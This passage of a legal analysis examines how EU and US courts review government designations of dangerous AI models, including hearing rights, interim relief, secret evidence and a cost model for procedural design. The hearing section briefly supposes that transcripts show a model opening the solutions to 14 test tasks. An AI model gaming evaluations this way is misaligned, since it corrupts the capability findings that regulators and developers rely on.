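Either side can appeal to the Court of Justice, again within two months and ten days, but only on points of law. That Court would not reconsider whether a benchmark was well designed unless the General Court had clearly distorted the evidence.

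### How closely judges check a capability finding

The standard for complex assessments comes from a dispute over a proposed merger between Tetra Laval, the world leader in drinks cartons, and Sidel, the leading French maker of equipment for plastic bottles. The Commission blocked the merger, predicting that Tetra Laval would use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for bottling equipment. The General Court annulled that decision. In February 2005 the Court of Justice rejected the Commission's appeal, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission loses appeal for annulment of Court of First Instance ruling* (2005).

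In *Commission of the European Communities v Tetra Laval BV* (2005), the Commission argued that the lower court had examined its assessment too closely. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has a margin of discretion in economic matters, but held that courts must still check its evidence. According to Mondaq, they check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether the Commission considered all the information it needed. The evidence must also be capable of supporting the conclusion. The General Court applied the same test to technical assessments in *Microsoft v Commission* (2007).

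A capability designation is a prediction too, and the table shows how a finding about biological weapons might fail each part of the test.

| The evidence must be | A finding that would fail |
|---|---|
| Accurate | The decision describes a test of the released model, but the testers used an earlier version |
| Reliable | No virologist checked the answer key |
| Consistent | Two official runs gave 59 and 68 percent, and the decision uses the higher score without explanation |
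| Complete | The Commission ignored another evaluator's contrary result |
| Capable of supporting the conclusion | The test measured recall of textbook facts, and the decision infers laboratory skill |

Judges would not choose between two defensible benchmarks or decide for themselves how much help a model may give a novice. They can appoint an expert to explain a technical dispute, and both sides' lawyers can question the expert at a hearing.

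In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026), the General Court reviewed the Commission's September 2023 decision to designate two of Meta's services, Messenger and Marketplace, under the Digital Markets Act. Meta argued that the Commission had misread data on how people opened Messenger. The court replied that, even if it had, most users still began their first session of the day in the separate Messenger app, so the finding stood. The court also gave no weight to a survey carried out after the decision.

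Meta won its challenge to the designation of Marketplace. Five weeks before the designation, it had limited how many listings each user could publish, which removed the criterion the Commission was using to identify business users. The Commission relied only on data from the three preceding years. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), a press release on the ruling, explains that relying on that data alone was an error of law and that the Commission's decision contained no concrete analysis of the change.

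An AI provider could use this ruling if it removed a model's access to dangerous tools after the Commission's tests but before the designation. The Commission would have to examine what difference the change made. If the provider made the change after the designation, the court would disregard it, and the provider could cite it only when asking for reassessment.

The court has much more power over fines than over designations. Article 101 of the AI Act gives it unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it may cancel, reduce or increase them. If the Commission fined a developer €40 million for late incident reports, the judges could lower the fine to €25 million or raise it to €50 million. But with a designation, they can only uphold it or annul it in whole or in part. The designation stands if the Commission's reading of the tests is reasonable, even if the judges would have read them differently.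 If the Commission's reasoning fails, the judges can't save the designation by substituting their own.

### When a missing hearing leads to annulment

A breach of the right to be heard does not automatically lead to annulment. In some cases, including a 2013 ruling on the detention of migrants, the Court of Justice asked whether the outcome could have been different without the breach. In others it required less. UPS, which had not seen the final version of the Commission's econometric model, only had to show that there was "even a slight chance" it could have defended itself better.

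*Foshan Shunde v Council* (2009) shows how little a company may have to prove. The Commission had provisionally accepted a Chinese ironing-board maker's claim to more favorable treatment in an anti-dumping case, but then changed its mind. It sent its final proposal to the Council before the company's ten-day response period ended. The General Court saw no harm in this, but the Court of Justice annulled the duty on the company's products because it could not rule out that a timely reply would have made a difference.

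The provider still has to explain what it would have said about the undisclosed evidence. For example, if a rival's transcripts show that a model could open the solutions to 14 test tasks, the provider should set out in its application how it would have used that fact. The challenge will be harder to win if the undisclosed evidence was minor. When Meta complained about new sources in the footnotes of its designation, the General Court replied that Meta had already been able to answer the points those sources supported. The court also noted that other evidence, which Meta had been able to address, supported the same conclusions.

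The "any uncertainty" test in *Hesai* is close to the UPS approach. The majority in *Anthropic* was more forgiving, because it inferred from a failed later hearing that an earlier one would have failed too. An EU court would be less likely to accept that reasoning. The Munich microscope judgment requires the hearing to take place during the procedure, and in *Solvay v Commission* (2011) the Court of Justice held that access to the file during a lawsuit does not cure an earlier refusal.

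A procedural win also has more effect in the EU courts than in the US. Hesai proved that it should have had a hearing but stayed on the Pentagon's list, whereas the EU courts would normally annul the designation of a provider that proved the same.

### Interim relief

Suing does not suspend a designation. The court may suspend it under Article 278 of the Treaty while the case continues, and may order other interim measures under Article 279. The President of the General Court normally decides these requests. The provider must have a serious case on the merits and must show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The President also weighs the provider's interests against the public's.

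Most providers would fail to show irreparable harm. EU judges, unlike the D.C. Circuit in Anthropic's case, generally treat lost money as repairable. They reason that a company can later claim damages from the Union, even though such claims rarely succeed.

EU courts make an exception if the loss would threaten the company's survival before judgment. A startup with €5 million that had to spend €6 million on testing and security because of its designation might qualify, unless a wealthy parent company or major shareholder could cover the difference. A large developer would have almost no chance of qualifying on compliance costs alone. An order keeping its model off the market would do far more damage, but the Commission would then argue that public safety outweighs the developer's interest.

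A provider can more easily get an interim order to protect secrets than to protect revenue, because no later judgment can make published information secret again. In 2013 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice upheld an order that stopped the Commission from publishing details of the glassmaker Pilkington's business in a cartel decision. A provider could seek a similar order if the public list of models with systemic risk were about to reveal a trade secret. It might also ask the court to suspend a demand for its model's weights, though it would have to show a real risk that they would leak from the Commission.

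### Secret security material

The General Court normally considers only material that both sides have seen. Article 105 of its rules makes an exception for material whose disclosure would harm the security of the Union or a member state, or the conduct of their international relations. The Article 105 procedure implements much of what the Court of Justice required in *Kadi II*.

A party that wants to rely on material without showing it to the other side submits it separately and explains why it must stay secret. The judges then decide whether the material is relevant and whether the secrecy is justified. If the secrecy isn't justified and the party still refuses to disclose the material, the judges return it and ignore it.

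If the secrecy is justified, the judges decide how to let the other side respond as fully as possible, for example by ordering a summary of the essential content. The party that submitted the material then has two weeks to withdraw it, and the court ignores it if they do. If the material is not withdrawn and is essential, the judges may rely on it as far as strictly necessary, taking into account that the other side could not answer it. The General Court (2016) and the Court of Justice (2016) have adopted matching security rules for such material. Article 105 does not provide for a special advocate.

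Article 105 could probably cover hazardous test data that belongs to a private evaluator, though no court appears to have ruled on this. The article requires that disclosure to the other side would harm security, not that the material be classified or belong to a government. The Commission could argue that disclosing an answer key showing which pathogen protocols work would harm security, because each additional copy increases the risk of a leak. It would have more trouble making that argument about the model's own answers, which the developer can produce at any time. An evaluator's commercial interest in continuing to sell its test would not be enough.

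Article 103 applies instead to purely commercial secrets that the court has ordered a party to produce. The judges can disclose the material if the recipients give specific undertakings, or they can order a non-confidential summary. They can also require the lawyers to read the material at the court's registry without making copies. But Article 103 is not among the exceptions to the rule that both sides must see the evidence, so the judges apparently can't base their decision on details they have withheld from one side. A developer will therefore want the court to treat an evaluator's test as a commercial secret, while the Commission will prefer to call it security material.

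Only a main party, meaning the developer or the Commission, can submit or withdraw material under Article 105. If the judges ordered a summary that the evaluator thought too revealing, the evaluator could not withdraw its test itself. An evaluator that works for the Commission should therefore settle in its contract who will decide whether to withdraw the test, and how quickly, since the Commission would have only two weeks.

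## How much process to require before a designation takes effect

Courts usually rule on a designation long after it has taken effect, so a developer's protection depends mostly on what the statute requires beforehand. A legislature could require a full hearing first, give the developer a few weeks to reply in writing and a fuller hearing after the decision, or let the designation take effect at once and provide for prompt review. Under *Hesai*, the US Constitution already requires a written exchange first if the designation takes away a protected interest, unless the agency shows a particular need to act sooner. Congress can require more, and any legislature has to decide what counts as an emergency.

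### A full hearing first

At a full hearing, the agency's testers would testify, the developer's lawyers could question them, and someone who had no part in the tests would decide the disputed facts. Such a hearing may be worth the trouble because a wrong designation can harm many companies besides the developer. TechNet and three other technology groups (Industry Trade Associations, 2026) told the D.C. Circuit that contractors use Claude to write code throughout their products and to test their security. Nobody can cleanly remove that code later, and contractors often can't tell which parts Claude helped write.

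The groups compared the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic to debarment, the procedure for barring a company from federal contracts. Debarment requires notice of the facts, a chance to respond and a written decision. But the comparison only partly supports requiring a full hearing. Under the longstanding federal rules, a contractor can call and confront witnesses only if its reply raises a genuine dispute about important facts. It also generally can't receive new contracts from the day an agency proposes to debar it.

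A full hearing also makes retaliation harder to hide, because officials have to defend their reasons under questioning. The trade groups called Anthropic's designation "an outcome in search of a justification". They pointed out that the department was still working with counterintelligence officials, even after the designation, to assess whether Anthropic's products might contain hidden flaws.

The main drawback of requiring a full hearing first is delay. The Financial Stability Oversight Council took about 17 months to designate MetLife after telling the company it was under review, and a court still found serious errors in the decision. A developer that earns $2 million a day from a model gains about $60 million from each month of delay, so it has a reason to ask for more documents and witnesses even if its case is weak. If the model is dangerous, people can misuse it until the hearing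 ends. A full hearing makes most sense before a nearly permanent measure, such as banning a company from a market, and only if a temporary order can deal with the danger in the meantime.

### A written reply first

Many mistakes in a technical finding are visible in the written record, so a few weeks of correspondence can catch them with little effort. But the developer has to see the evidence before it replies, as the Pentagon's listing of the drug-research company WuXi AppTec shows.

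In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes almost two years of contact between WuXi and the department. WuXi briefed Pentagon officials in August 2024, answered their written questions and did not appear on the next list. It briefed them again in November 2025, unaware that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had told congressional committees a month earlier that the company should be listed. In February 2026, the department published a list that included WuXi and withdrew it about an hour later. On June 8, WuXi wrote to Feinberg disputing all three claims in that list, and the department listed the company again within hours.

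WuXi first saw the report behind the listing during its lawsuit. Until then it could deny that the Chinese state owned it, but it couldn't point out that the department had misread the 5.32 percent figure in a web posting. A statute that only requires an agency to "consult" a developer would likewise allow the agency to designate an AI company without first showing it the evidence.

A written reply has weaknesses too. Officials may read it after they have made up their minds, and a written exchange is a poor way to settle a dispute between two virologists about whether a protocol would work. The later hearing should deal with such disputes, and the statute should set a deadline for it, such as 60 days. Advance notice also gives a developer time to publish its model's weights, although an agency with evidence of such a plan could justify acting first under *Hesai*.

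### Immediate effect with prompt review

American law has long let officials act against an immediate danger before holding a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), health inspectors wanted to seize and destroy 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten. The Supreme Court ruled that they did not need to hold a hearing first, because someone might eat the poultry in the meantime. A model that people are already using to attack hospitals presents the same problem on a larger scale.

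Thayer also thinks that officials who answer to the public should decide how much operational risk the military accepts, and that a vendor can create such a risk without intending sabotage. He accepts that courts must still review national security claims. Thayer was writing about how far judges should defer to the Pentagon, but his argument also favors letting officials act before a developer has finished objecting. The D.C. Circuit majority similarly treated balancing the risks of a new technology as part of the Secretary's job.

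In *Cold Storage*, the Court assumed that the owner could sue for damages if the poultry turned out to be fit to eat. A wrongly designated developer usually has no such remedy. In WuXi's case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the company could not recover its commercial losses from the government, which is generally immune from such claims. Congress could provide a similar remedy by compensating developers for emergency designations that prove wrong. That would also discourage officials from claiming urgency without good reason, though it might make them hesitate in a real emergency.

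The government argued that WuXi's customers would come back once the department removed it from the list, since several had only paused their work, but the judge disagreed. Moving a drug program to another supplier can mean revalidating the manufacturing process and making new regulatory filings, and a customer that has done this once is unlikely to do it again. Switching AI models is usually easier, so more of a developer's customers might return, though those that had rebuilt their software around a rival's model would have less reason to.

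Letting a designation take effect before full process also depends on a clear definition of urgency. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the D.C. Circuit's April order described the questions in the case as "novel and difficult," including the question of what counts as an urgent national security interest. The trade groups cited press reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's newer Mythos model that same month, although the NSA is part of the department that had declared the company an urgent risk. A statute could require officials to explain such conduct if they want to keep an emergency designation in force.

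### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented, except for one time period taken from Anthropic's case. An agency's tests indicate that a new model is dangerous, and the finding has an 80 percent chance of being right. If it is right, a designation would prevent an expected H million dollars of harm each day. If it is wrong, a designation would cost the developer and its customers $2 million a day, plus a lasting loss of $150 million from customers who never return.

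A 21-day written reply would reduce the chance of error from 20 to 8 percent, and a 180-day hearing would reduce it to 3 percent. A court corrects any remaining error 205 days after the designation takes effect, the time Anthropic waited for its appellate ruling. If the designation takes effect at once, the developer sends the same reply afterward, and on day 30 an open-minded reviewer corrects the errors that an earlier reply would have prevented.

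An error that lasts 205 days therefore costs $560 million (205 × 2 + 150), and one that lasts 30 days costs $210 million. The table gives the expected costs in millions of dollars.

| Design | Harm while waiting | Cost of errors | Total if H is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hearing first | 180 × 0.8 × H = 144H | 0.03 × 560 = 16.8 | 160.8 |
| Written reply first | 21 × 0.8 × H = 16.8H | 0.08 × 560 = 44.8 | 61.6 |
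| Immediate effect, review by day 30 | 0 | 0.12 × 210 + 0.08 × 560 = 70 | 70 |

With these numbers, it is best to hold a full hearing first if the preventable harm is below about $220,000 a day, and to allow a written reply first if the harm is between that figure and $1.5 million. Above $1.5 million a day, the designation should take effect at once.

Immediate effect is better than waiting 21 days for a written reply when H, the daily harm from delaying a correct designation, is above an upper limit of e(Wd + S) / (21p). Here p is the chance that the finding is right, e is how much the reply reduces the chance of error, W is the daily cost of a wrongful designation, d is the number of days before a later review corrects it, and S is the lasting loss. Changing one assumption at a time changes this limit substantially.

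| Assumption | Daily harm above which immediate effect is better |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | $1.5 million |
| The finding has a 95 percent chance of being right, and the reply cuts error from 5 to 2 percent | $320,000 |
| The finding has a 60 percent chance of being right, and the reply cuts error from 40 to 16 percent | $4 million |
| All customers return after a correction | $430,000 |
| The later review takes 205 days instead of 30 | $4 million |
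| The reply cuts error only from 20 to 18 percent | $250,000 |

The last row resembles the D.C. Circuit's view of Anthropic's case, in which both sides agreed on the decisive facts and a reply could have corrected little. The row above it shows that when the later review is slow, the harm has to be much greater before acting first is worthwhile.

H is the least reliable number. A harm of $1.5 million a day is equivalent to a one-in-a-million daily chance of a $1.5 trillion disaster, and nobody can measure a probability that small, so officials could justify either design by choosing the right H. But H counts only the harm that a designation would prevent during the wait. If the weights have been public for months, or the developer has already blocked the dangerous uses, H may be close to zero even for a very dangerous model. An agency that claims an emergency should therefore have to explain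 what harm the designation would prevent in the next three weeks, as well as how bad the worst outcome could be.

The example also assumes that the reply never leads officials to drop a correct finding. Some replies will, but a review after the designation carries nearly the same risk.

### How long the procedures take

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly in July 2026, and by mid-November British officials had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, two models later. The table compares the procedures using this pace of roughly one new model every two months.

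| Period | Length | New models from one developer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to answer before an EU fine | 21 days | None |
| Time to answer under section 4713 | 30 days | None |
| WuXi: listing to preliminary injunction | 60 days | About 1 |
| Anthropic: notice to the D.C. Circuit's ruling | 205 days | 3 |
| MetLife: first notice to designation | About 17 months | 8 |
| Hesai: first listing to appellate ruling | About 30 months | 15 |

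Even these figures understate the wait, because Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still undecided in late November, as Morse noted, and Hesai won only a new procedure. An agency that gave each model a 180-day hearing would soon run about three hearings at once for a single developer. It might avoid this by designating a family of models together, but then any mistake would carry over to each successor, and the developer would need a better hearing.

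For most capability designations, the law should give the developer about 21 days to reply in writing before the designation takes effect, with the agency disclosing its evidence at the start of that period. To use an emergency exception, the agency should have to explain in writing what would happen if it waited those 21 days. The emergency order should lapse after about 30 days unless a reviewer who took no part in the original finding has heard the developer and confirmed the order.

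### Making the choice less costly

An agency and a developer can agree on a test protocol before the test is run. The protocol could specify the model version, number of attempts, tools, safeguards and scoring rules, while the questions stay secret. The developer's reply to the result could then focus on whether the testers followed the protocol. Testing methods become outdated quickly, so the agency should be able to change the protocol, with notice, until it sees the score.

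The EU's 2026 procedural regulation lets the European Commission keep a standing list of independent experts, so it could vet virologists before it needs one. The Commission can also invite a provider to propose methods for sharing information in real time. But the regulation does not require the Commission to agree on a test protocol with the provider.

A company's reply is more likely to matter when the evaluator and the decision-maker are separate. The department's internal report on WuXi was dated May 29, 2026, more than three months after the department first published the sentence the report was supposed to justify, and the sentence did not change. WuXi had also addressed its last letter to the official who had already told Congress that the company belonged on the list.

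The EU rules leave a similar gap. The Commission may appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators without a call for candidates, and the regulation does not expressly exclude members who voted for the alert that started the case. The Commission could avoid the problem by appointing someone else. An agency with few specialists would find it hard to separate the two roles completely, but it could at least have a different official read the developer's reply.

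Lighter duties during a challenge can reduce the harm on both sides. The developer might accept temporary limits, such as keeping its weights private, while the agency delays publication and any ban on contracts. Suppose in the example these limits cut the preventable harm by 70 percent and cost a wrongly accused developer $200,000 a day. Allowing a written reply first would then remain the better design until the harm reached about $4.8 million a day, instead of $1.5 million. The limits are useful only if the agency can check compliance, and they would not help with weights that are already public.

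A statute could also suspend the heaviest duties when a developer sues. The ACLU and CDT supported temporary relief for Anthropic in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), but the D.C. Circuit refused to grant that relief. An automatic suspension would give every developer a reason to sue, so a judge should be able to end it quickly if the case is weak.

Expiry dates make an agency reconsider a designation only if renewal requires new evidence and a new hearing. The Pentagon must review its list of Chinese military companies at least once a year, but after it listed Hesai again in June 2026, the D.C. Circuit observed that the failure to give a hearing "may already have recurred." Expiry suits a criterion that compares a model with its rivals, since a leading model soon falls behind, but it works less well for a criterion based on absolute danger. A model that can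 guide someone through making a pathogen can still do so after better models appear.

### Interim measures in the EU

The European Commission has already chosen immediate effect for some emergencies. Under Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can do this only if it has made a preliminary finding of an infringement and the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. The provider can challenge the order in court.

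These conditions exclude some cases that a legislator might want to cover. Article 5(3) does not reach a dangerous model whose provider has obeyed every rule. The provider of a model below the compute threshold has few duties to break until the Commission designates the model, so the Commission might have to designate it first and then find that the provider breached the new duties. Article 52 does not expressly require a hearing before designation either, so a provider could face both decisions in quick succession without a clear right under the AI Act's own procedures to respond first.

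Article 5(3) has weaker safeguards than comparable EU laws. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can order interim measures only after it has opened proceedings, only if there is a risk of serious and irreparable damage, and only for a specified period, which it can renew. Article 5(3) requires serious damage but not irreparable damage, and it sets no time limit. It does not require the Commission to hear the provider before or after the order, to review the order, or to open proceedings by a deadline. The provider may also have to wait months for preliminary findings before it can see the file.

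General EU law fills part of the gap. The Charter's right to be heard still applies, and Article 94 of the AI Act may add a prompt hearing and review after an urgent measure. A provider might also challenge Article 5(3). The AI Act lets the Commission write detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for fines, and a power to keep a model off the market is hard to describe as an arrangement or a safeguard of that kind. The Commission could answer that the Act already lets it ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and that the regulation only sets out when it may do so. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

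A mistaken order that keeps a model off the market does far more harm than a mistaken designation that adds duties, so such orders need a faster review. The Commission could provide one without amending the regulation. Each order could include the test results that support it, give the developer 10 working days to reply to officials who did not run the tests, and expire after 30 days.
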